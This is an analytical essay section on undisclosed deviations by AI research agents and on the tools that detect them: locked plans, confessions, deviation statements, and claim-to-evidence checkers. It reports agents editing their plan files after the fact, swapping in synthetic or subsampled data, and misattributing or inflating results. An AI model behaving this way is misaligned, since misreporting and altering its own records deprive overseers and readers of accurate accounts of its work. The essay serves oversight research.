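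Preregistration may help even when many departures go undisclosed. *Preregistration in practice* summarises a comparison in which 64% of preregistered psychology papers reported positive results, against 79% of other papers. For registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the researchers collect data, the gap was much wider, at 44% against 96%. Researchers choose whether to preregister, and those who do may be testing riskier ideas, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. But a registered report removes a reason to hide a failure, because the journal has already agreed to publish. A developer could similarly approve an agent's plan first, then give full credit for carrying it out and reporting it accurately, whatever the result.

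### Which rules suit a research agent

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for people who study the behaviour of AI agents. One such experiment might test whether an irrelevant number shifts a model's estimates. In a simulation of 2,430 versions of it, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on choices such as the model and the prompt. A researcher who tried many versions could report whichever result they liked.

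Several items in the template also suit agents that do the research themselves.

| Item in Vaccaro's template | Equivalent for a research agent | Deviation that readers could then spot |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Exact dataset version and pretrained checkpoint | Training from random parameters after a failed download |
| Limits on time and retries | Time limit, hardware and number of attempts per run | Extra compute, or reruns in search of a lucky score |
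| History of pilot tests | List of trial runs and their results | A trial score in place of the full run's score |
| Rules for excluding responses | Rules for what counts as a failed run | Crashed conditions that vanish from the paper |
| Full list of variants, all to be reported | Every planned dataset, baseline and seed | A baseline that never ran |
| Decision rules for later stages | What to cut, and in what order, if the experiment doesn't fit | A cut that the agent improvised |

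The template also requires the exact wording of every prompt. This is essential when agents are the subjects of an experiment, because the prompt is then part of what the researcher is testing. A research agent's prompt is worth keeping too, but readers can't tell from it how many pictures the agent used for training.

The decision rules are probably the most useful item. A plan could state that if a run exceeds the GPU's memory, the agent should add up gradients over smaller batches of images, and that if the runs won't finish in time, it should drop the third seed before reducing the data. An agent that follows such a rule hasn't deviated from its plan, and someone judged the cut acceptable before time ran short. The paper still has to report the actual number of seeds.

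### Keeping the original plan

Vaccaro considers the objection that researchers could try many experiments in private and preregister only the one that worked. To address this, the template requires a history of pilot tests, though Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher could still lie about that history.

A research agent can cheat even more easily in one respect, because its plan is usually a file it can edit. Kimi-K3 rewrote its plan file to match a script it had already used. A timestamp proves little about when the plan was written if the agent also writes the timestamp.

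Developers have a control that no psychology journal has, because an agent works inside a harness. The harness can block the first run until there is a plan, then copy the plan somewhere the agent can't edit it. It can save every later version in the same way and record when each run started. As long as the agent has no other computer to use, it can't run the experiment first and pass off a plan written afterward as the original.

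Agents must still be able to change their plans. *An inductive bias for slowly changing features in human reinforcement learning* reports that its first two experiments departed from their preregistration because they were used to refine the task and the analysis. It then describes a repeat of the second experiment that strictly followed an updated plan, registered beforehand. An agent can often repeat a small experiment overnight, so it could save the amended plan and rerun the experiment with new seeds.

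Agents need to report their deviations even though the harness logs everything they do, because few readers would search thousands of steps for a missing seed. In an analysis of 105 of the submissions to *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues found that Kimi-K3's runs had a median of 4,409 recorded steps.

NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Nihar Shah, whose team caught two research systems misreporting their experiments, wants logs of what an agent tried, what failed and what it reported. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) partly does this by publishing the plans, events, claims, reviews and code behind five papers by agents. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that papers include a graph of everything the agent did. Such records help auditors, but readers also need a short list of the important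 deviations from the plan.

### Rules already tried on agents

Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, required AI systems as lead authors. It received 315 submissions and accepted 48. Each paper came with an AI Involvement Checklist, which rated four stages of the work from A (at least 95% human) to D (at least 95% AI). The conference was partly a response to researchers concealing their use of AI, which is a different problem from concealing deviations. In Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*, co-organiser James Zou says people have an incentive to hide or minimise their use of AI.

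The ratings show who did the work, but not whether it followed the plan, and they leave a lot of room for interpretation. Trehan and Chopra gave their jailbreak paper a D for writing and described the human role as a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing. Elsewhere, they describe two rounds of editing by people and Claude Code together, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims. Both descriptions may be compatible with 5% human work, but they would give a reader different impressions. Trehan and Chopra wrote openly about their failures, so the problem is probably that the question is too broad. Asking them to list every claim that a person had changed would have produced a more useful answer.

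*Into the Unknown* had stricter rules. Agents had to submit a record of attempted work as well as the timestamped plan file and the training logs. The task specification stated these requirements in full, but 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records. GPT-6-Astra met the requirements in six of its 15 submissions and Claude-Fable-5 in one, while the other seven agents never did.

The figure of 128 covers any inadequate file, so it doesn't show how many agents failed to write a plan in time. A poor record also doesn't mean that the paper is false. Every submission by GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Opus-5.5 had inadequate files, yet ten of their papers passed on integrity, while Claude-Fable-5's one adequate submission failed. The result mainly shows that instructions alone don't reliably get agents to fill in forms. A harness could instead reject any submission with a missing file,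 which would at least guarantee something to check.

The largest trial of reporting rules for agents ended in November 2026. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) summarises the trial's preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists* by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. For 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms. They wrote 936 studies and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them.

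This kind of ledger makes it hard to invent a number, but it is less useful against unreported deviations, because the number is often real. In the PPO reproduction, for example, the agent could have linked its CartPole score to a real file while still claiming success at continuous control. If agents also had to link each number to an item in the plan, readers could find the missing experiments by looking for items without numbers.

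In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication. According to Maier, nobody required them to do this. This is encouraging, but we don't know how many claims needed correcting, so we can't tell how many errors the agents left uncorrected.

The community also gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. That low share is consistent with agents having less reason to hide a failure when it doesn't count against them. But there was no comparison group without equal credit, and the agents still exaggerated. The journal that one laboratory set up for agents' papers flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions.

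### Confessions in a separate report

An agent has little incentive to admit a deviation in a paper that determines its reward. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it was given and states whether it followed each one. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

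This removes the incentive to stay silent, since an admission does not count against the model on the task. OpenAI reported that, on average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, that figure is a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed could be much higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of the responses, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

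The tests covered behaviours such as reward hacking and ignoring instructions, but did not include full research papers. A research agent's confession would also leave the paper itself unchanged, so someone would have to use it to correct the paper or publish the two together. If developers started marking down papers because of what the confessions revealed, agents would again have a reason to hide their cuts.

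### A deviation statement for one run

A deviation statement discloses departures from the plan in the paper itself, next to the results they affect. In the invented example below, the plan was to train an image classifier on 50,000 pictures with three seeds, and the agent had 12 hours to compare a new method with a baseline. The agent departed from the plan twice, at different times and for different reasons, so each departure has its own column.

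| | Training data | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | 50,000 pictures and 5,000 steps per run | Three seeds per method, six runs in total |
| **Done** | 5,000 pictures, chosen at random within each class, and 500 steps per run | One seed per method, two runs in total |
| **When decided** | After 30 minutes, at step 625 of the first run | After about 80 minutes, when both short runs had finished |
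| **Reason** | A full run takes 4 hours, so six would take 24 | The first result looked clear. The other four runs would have taken 96 minutes, and over ten hours remained |
| **Before or after results** | Before any test scores | After test scores of 84% for the new method and 82% for the baseline |
| **Likely effect** | Both scores are probably lower than with all the data. The gap could be larger, smaller or reversed | The 2-point gap could be due to chance, and there is no measure of the spread |
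| **Claims affected** | The paper can't claim an improvement "on the full dataset" | The paper can't call the new method "consistently" better |

Both versions of the experiment make ten passes through the data (epochs), but the version with 5,000 pictures takes only a tenth as many steps. An agent that compared only its epoch setting with the plan would miss this change.

The first departure is easy to defend because the agent based it on a measured running time and made it before having any results that could bias the decision. A reader might have preferred one full-size run of each method, which would have taken eight hours, and the statement includes enough information for the reader to raise that objection.

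The second departure is much worse. An agent that stops after one seed when the result is favourable, and runs more when it isn't, will report inflated improvements on average. The statement also shows that the agent had time for the missing runs. A supervisor who read it would tell the agent to do them, and an agent that had to write down such a reason might do them without being told.

The abstract should also reflect the statement. It could read, "With one seed and a tenth of the training images, the new method scored 84% and the baseline 82%."

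### Statements that turn into boilerplate

If every paper must include a deviation statement, agents may learn to write one that satisfies the rule without revealing anything. For example, "We scaled down some experiments because of limited compute" would be true of many papers. In InnovationEval, Claude-Fable-5's passing mention of its reruns already came close to this.

The best protection is a form with a row for every item in the plan, where the agent must enter the planned value, the actual value and the file that contains the evidence. Where the form requires a number, such as the number of seeds, the agent can't give a vague description instead. The agent must also fill in the rows where nothing changed, so that an empty row can't be mistaken for compliance. Automated checks can then compare the entries with the logs.

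Too much disclosure can also hide a deviation. An agent could list 60 renamed files and changed defaults and disclose a missing baseline only in row 43. The paper should therefore first report the deviations that affect its main claims and put the complete form in an appendix.

Even a good statement will be dropped if reviewers penalize it. In the study of 936 agents, reviewing agents that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these disclosed the limitation. According to the journal's editor, itself an agent, such reviewers "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

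Marking down a disclosed weakness as heavily as a hidden one gives authors a reason to stay silent, even if the reviewers were right about the quality of the work. Reviewers should therefore treat an undisclosed deviation as the more serious fault.

### Departures the agent doesn't know about

A harder objection is that an agent can't report deviating from a plan it has lost track of. Claude-Fable-5 trusted its faulty checker, so it would probably have written "none" in a deviation statement.

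A form that the harness fills in from the saved plan would largely solve this problem. It would have a row for each of the four kernel families at parameter value 6, with the planned run already entered and a blank for the results file. No such file existed, so the agent would have had to notice the gap or invent an entry. An invented entry would be easy to catch and much harder to excuse than a faulty checker.

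The agent should also record each departure from the plan as it happens, before it loses track of when and why it made the change. Trehan and Chopra had their coding agent write a log at the end of every session, which is why there is a record of the switch away from the tree search in WM-1. When several agents share the work, the one that changes the code should log the change in a file that the writing agent has to open.

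Neither measure helps when the agent fails to detect its own deviation. In Trehan and Chopra's second world-model project, the agent's code included the planned training objective but also blocked its signal, so the objective had no effect. An agent filling in the form would have marked that item as done and pointed to the line of code that implements it. To discover the deviation, someone would have had to read the surrounding code or notice that the model wasn't learning.

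## Checking the paper against the plan, code and logs

When an agent doesn't notice or doesn't report a deviation, someone else has to find it. Reading the paper is rarely enough, because a false method section can look just like a true one.

### What the text alone can show

Occasionally a score is implausibly high. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, the invented task of classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data.

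They found no such training in 40 runs. But in seven of the runs, the system had used only part of the data or had generated its own. In four of these, the reported accuracy was between 97% and 100%, which is impossible on the real test set. The other three had reported accuracies of 80.3%, 71% and 66%, against ceilings of 80%, 70% and 70%, and few readers would question those. In the run that scored 66%, Agent Laboratory used synthetic data to speed up training or prototyping, according to its log. The paper doesn't mention this.

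A supervisor could deliberately build such a ceiling into a task. It would expose only substitutions that raise the score, and only to readers who know where the ceiling is.

Other faults can't be found by reading the paper. Both systems use a language model to score their experiments and pick the best one, and this model has access to the test results. Luo and colleagues gave the scorer sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 never picked that experiment before the reversal and picked it 49% of the time afterwards. A paper about the chosen experiment would report a real score but show no sign of the other four experiments.

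To measure how much the logs and code help, Luo and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four kinds of fault in the two systems' projects. For each kind they used 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The model received only the paper in one condition, and the paper, logs and code in the other.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
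|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80% | 22% |
| Misleading metric | 49% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Choosing what to report by its test score | 53.5% | 70% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as a coin toss. The logs and code made a large difference, but a false-alarm rate of 30% is high. Suppose a quarter of papers have a fault. The model would correctly flag 78% of those and wrongly flag 30% of the rest, so the share of flagged papers that really had the fault would be

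(0.25 × 0.78) / (0.25 × 0.78 + 0.75 × 0.30) ≈ 46%

The test also provides little evidence about unreported deviations in particular, because the four faults don't include undisclosed subsampling or synthetic data. Some of the test cases were artificial. None of the real projects trained on test data, so Luo and colleagues edited the code by hand to introduce this fault and changed the logs to match. A real agent's log may not record the fault so clearly. The systems and the reviewing model date from 2025, so the accuracies are a poor guide to what current models can find.

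### Reviewers who can open the files

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison using review scores. A Stanford reviewing tool that reads only the manuscript scored each of their agents' papers from 0 to 10, and then three reviewing agents with access to the workspace scored the same papers.

| Agent | Manuscript only | With the files | Drop | Papers that contradict their artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
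| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 0.85 | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 0.42 | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 0.86 | 77% |

When reviewers saw only the manuscript, Claude Code's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Codex's papers seldom contradicted their artifacts, and their scores fell the least when reviewers could open those files.

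The drop can't be attributed to the files alone, because the reviewers also changed. The three agents may give lower scores than the Stanford tool would for the same paper. The Stanford tool is also a weak measure of quality, since its average scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers.

Comparing research areas partly avoids this problem. Harsher reviewers would lower the scores of all an agent's papers by about the same amount, but the drop was larger for papers from areas that need a GPU, by 0.64 points for Codex and 0.70 for Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues note that GPU experiments are harder to run correctly, while agents find it easier to write a polished paper in these well-established fields. This pattern would be expected if reviewers were using the files to find faults that they couldn't see in the text.

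Reviewers with the same files can still disagree. *Beyond fabrication* regraded 30 of the papers from *Into the Unknown*, replacing the official judge, GPT-6-Astra, with Claude-Opus-5.5. It used the same instructions and criteria but a different harness. GPT-6-Astra had passed six of the 30 papers on integrity, and Claude-Opus-5.5 passed 12. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, seven passed only with Claude-Opus-5.5 and one passed only with GPT-6-Astra.

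Nobody has checked which judge was right where they disagreed. The second judge was most lenient towards agents from its own developer, Anthropic, but with so few papers this could be chance. Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight) in the same order. The finding that 84% of the papers in *Into the Unknown* failed on integrity therefore depends a good deal on the choice of judge, while the comparison between the groups seems to depend on it less.

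### Fixing the constraints before the run

Yu and colleagues built ABE-Ralph so that a reviewer who opens a large workspace knows what to look for. Before an agent reproduces a published experiment, the system records the experiment's requirements in a contract, a structured text file that both the agent and the checking software read. The contract contains three kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | What it fixes | Example |
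|---|---|---|
| Structural | Components that the code must contain | The decoder and skip connections of U-Net |
| Procedural | Data, training and settings | A minimum number of training examples |
| Evaluative | Metrics, baselines and claims | F1 score, where higher is better |

The agent first reads the contract and searches for the datasets it names. In a strict mode, the program stops if the agent can't find them, so the agent can't invent substitutes. The agent then looks for an existing implementation, drafts a design, tries the code on a few samples and starts the full run. Finally, it compares the results with the contract and may revise the code and run it again.

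After a crash, the agent can change how the program runs but not anything the contract holds fixed. If the program runs out of memory, for example, the agent is not allowed to shrink the images from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64.

To illustrate such a rule with invented figures, suppose the contract fixes the image size and requires 32 images per training step. The model takes up 2 gigabytes and each image another 0.3. With a micro-batch (the number of images in memory at once) of 32, a step needs 2 + 32 × 0.3 = 11.6 gigabytes and crashes on a GPU that has 8. The agent could try three repairs, each of which would stop the crash.

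| Repair | Memory needed | Image size | Images per training step | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the images | 2.6 GB | 64 × 64 | 32 | Broken |
| Halve the micro-batch to 16 and change nothing else | 6.8 GB | 256 × 256 | 16 | Broken |
| Halve the micro-batch and add up the gradients of two before each step | 6.8 GB | 256 × 256 | 32 | Kept |

Software can tell these apart without understanding the experiment, by checking in the configuration that the image size is still 256 and that the micro-batch size times the number of micro-batches per step is still 32. It needs both checks because the second repair would pass the image-size check.

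### Three checks after the run

When the run has finished, ABE-Ralph applies three checks, and a reproduction has to pass all of them. The first is numerical. If m is the new method's score in the reproduction, b is the baseline's, and m\* and b\* are the published scores, the check requires

sign(m − b) = sign(m\* − b\*) and |m − m\*| / |m\*| ≤ ε

The same method must win, and its score must be close to the published one. Yu and colleagues' sample contract sets an expected score of 0.78 on one measure with a 5% tolerance, so a score of 0.75 would pass if it also beat the baseline.

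Comparing a reproduction's result with the published one does not show whether the agent followed the plan. An agent can pass this check by replacing the method with a lookup that returns the published result. It fails if it follows the plan exactly and gets a different result, even though a reproduction is worth doing only if its result could differ.

The other two checks are meant to catch the lookup. In the first, a language model judges whether the code, logs and claims are consistent with each other. The second parses the program and tests whether its structure resembles that of the published method and contains the required components.

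The pseudocode in the appendix describes a simpler system. The numerical check only searches the results file for the names of the datasets and the method, and the final verdict doesn't depend on whether this check passed. The language model receives the paper's claims and the agent's own report, but no logs or code, so it is doing manuscript-only review. The structural check searches the main program for the name of each required component. The sample contract lists no required components, so this check would pass any program. If the software works as the pseudocode describes, the contract is the more valuable half of the system.

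Yu and colleagues measured each check's contribution by switching it off. The complete system scored 44.2 out of 100. Without the numerical check the score fell by 0.7 points, without the structural check by 1.6, and without the language-model review by 5.5. They conclude that the review matters most for containing deviations.

The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. According to the appendix, switching off a check meant removing instructions from the working agent's prompt, such as the instruction to audit its results in depth. The losses therefore show how much worse the agent's work gets with less guidance. The score also measures design, reliability, rigour and completeness, not how many deviations each check caught. Completeness has a weight of 0.3, so a fall of about 18 points in completeness alone would produce the whole 5.5-point loss. The complete system scored 58.8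 in the main comparison, which differs from 44.2 by more than all three losses combined. A better test would plant known deviations in finished runs and count how many each check finds.

### Tracing each number to its run

ABE-Ralph starts from the plan and checks for what is missing, while *Beyond fabrication* starts from the paper and checks whether each number came from the result that the sentence or table describes.

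Searching the agent's files for a number hardly works as a check, because a large workspace contains so many numbers that nearly any value turns up somewhere. In a sample of claims labelled by human annotators, a plain search accepted between 87% and 95% of the numbers that lacked proper support. It also accepted about 88% of values that researchers had deliberately made wrong.

About four in five unsupported numbers appear in the agent's files but are misattributed in the paper, which is the main reason the search fails. In one paper, the agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. In another, it reported a score from the baseline as its own method's. A reported overhead factor of 1.57 matched only a logged running time of 1.57 seconds. Some agents reported the result of a single seed as the average over several, which is also an unreported deviation if the other seeds never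 ran.

The checker in *Beyond fabrication* therefore compares words as well as values. Let C be the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper and E the set of words that label a matching entry in the files, such as the file name and the column heading. The score of the match is

|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the words that the sentence and the label share, and the denominator lowers the score of long labels that would overlap with almost any sentence. Suppose a sentence has 12 meaningful words and an entry's label has five. If they share four words, there are 13 different words in total and the score is 4 / (√13 × √12) ≈ 0.32. If they share only one, the score is 1 / (√16 × √12) ≈ 0.07, which is below the checker's minimum of 0.12.

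The checker then repeats the search with decoys, which are slightly wrong versions of the same number. For a reported 0.4583, ten decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the reported number only if that number scores higher than every decoy. In a file with hundreds of similar results under similar labels, some decoy will often match just as well, which makes the original match weak evidence.

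In one real case, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749, and its files contained the value 0.87487 labelled as that entropy. The match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. In another, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result.

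The words and the decoys guard against different errors. Removing the decoys did not change how often the annotators agreed with a certification, because most errors in the sample were real numbers in the wrong place. But the checker certified 18.9% of the deliberately wrong values without decoys and 1.3% with them, so decoys would matter more for an agent that invents numbers.

Over the whole labelled sample, the checker certified 85 numbers, and the annotators could trace 78 of them (92%) to the right source. But it certified only about 23% of the numbers in the papers set aside for the final test. The annotators could trace 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers sampled from those papers, so an auditor who treated "not certified" as "false" would usually be wrong.

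Claude-Opus-5.5, a language model given the same evidence, had the opposite weakness. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the sample's 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted only seven. It makes sense to use both, with the checker confirming the numbers it can trace and the model sorting the rest for a person to examine.

*Beyond fabrication* also ran the checker on 99 papers from *Into the Unknown*. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The study attributes this gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, but traceability can't explain all of it. In the final test, the checker certified only about a third of the traceable numbers. At that rate, it could not have certified 76% of an agent's numbers even if all of them were traceable. Some agents' files must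 be much easier for the checker to read, perhaps because those agents label their results with the same words they use in their papers.

A more basic limit for finding unreported deviations is that the checker ignores whole numbers, because most are counts, years or labels that would match too many things. This excludes the numbers of pictures, seeds and epochs. The official judge caught two misreported numbers that the checker would have skipped. One agent claimed 400 epochs when its logs showed 320, and another claimed ten seeds when it had run nine.

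### Where the list of runs comes from

Whole numbers like these are easy to check against a plan, as long as it is the right plan. In the running example, the plan calls for two methods with three seeds each, or six runs on 50,000 pictures. The agent's launcher is set to one seed and 5,000 pictures. A completion checker needs a list of expected runs, which it could take from three places.

| Source of the list | Runs expected | Runs found | Verdict |
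|---|---|---|---|
| The launcher | 2 | 2 | Complete |
| The plan file, after the agent has edited it to match the launcher | 2 | 2 | Complete |
| The plan as saved before the first run | 6 | 2 | Four runs missing |

Only the last list shows the missing runs. Claude-Fable-5's checker used the first list, so it reported that every run had finished. A changed setting can be missed in the same way. The logs and the launcher both give 5,000 images, so the change shows up only when the logs are compared with the saved plan, which gives 50,000.

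A contract in the style of ABE-Ralph can fall short of the original plan in the same way, because someone has to write it. GPT-4.1 generated the sample contract from a published paper. The contract lists two datasets and a baseline but sets no number of seeds and no minimum amount of training data, so a run could satisfy every line and still be much smaller than the published experiment. The person who wants the result should therefore read the contract before the first run, when adding a missing line takes a minute.

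### What still gets through

Each method misses different kinds of deviation. The third row describes ABE-Ralph using Yu and colleagues' formulas, which define it more generously than their pseudocode does.

| Method | Runs that the agent never logged | Vague plans | Changes that no rule covers | Real numbers from the wrong experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper alone | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the score is implausible | Missed |
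| A model reading the paper, code and logs | Missed, unless other files mention them | Left to the model's judgement | Sometimes noticed | Sometimes noticed |
| Contract and three checks | Extra runs missed, planned runs noticed if absent | Can't be turned into rules | Left to the language-model review | Missed if the value is in the expected range |
| Claim-to-evidence checker | Missed | Not examined | Not examined | Mostly left uncertified |

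Extra runs are the hardest to find. A planned run that never happened leaves a gap in the list, but if an agent makes 20 runs, deletes 19 and reports the best one, nothing in the workspace shows that the others happened. The evidence has to come from a record the agent can't alter, such as the computing service's log of GPU use. If the logged runs account for 48 minutes and the GPU was busy for six hours, about five hours of work are missing from the logs. Some of that may be innocent debugging, but the auditor can ask how the time was used.

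No method can check a paper against a vague plan, since no program can test whether an agent trained a model "for long enough". This can be fixed before the agent starts by replacing the phrase with a number or a stopping rule such as "until the validation score has not improved for five epochs".

Rules also catch only the changes that someone anticipated. A search for required components would have passed Trehan and Chopra's second world-model project, where the code contained the planned training objective but blocked its gradient. A test of the program's behavior would have caught this, for example by computing the objective's gradient for the parameters it is supposed to train and raising an alarm if it is exactly zero. But every important component needs such a test, and an agent may still break the experiment in a way that none of the tests cover.

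Reported numbers need to be checked against both the results files and the saved plan, because each check can miss problems that the other can catch. Suppose the agent reports that its new method reached 84.2%, and its results file contains 0.842, labelled as the new method's test accuracy. The claim-to-evidence checker would correctly confirm that the number came from the agent's run. But the run used 5,000 pictures and one seed, and only a comparison with the saved plan would show that this was not the planned experiment. If the agent had instead completed all six planned runs and then copied 84.2% from an early trial, the plan comparison would find every planned run, and only the claim-to-evidence checker could detect the problem.
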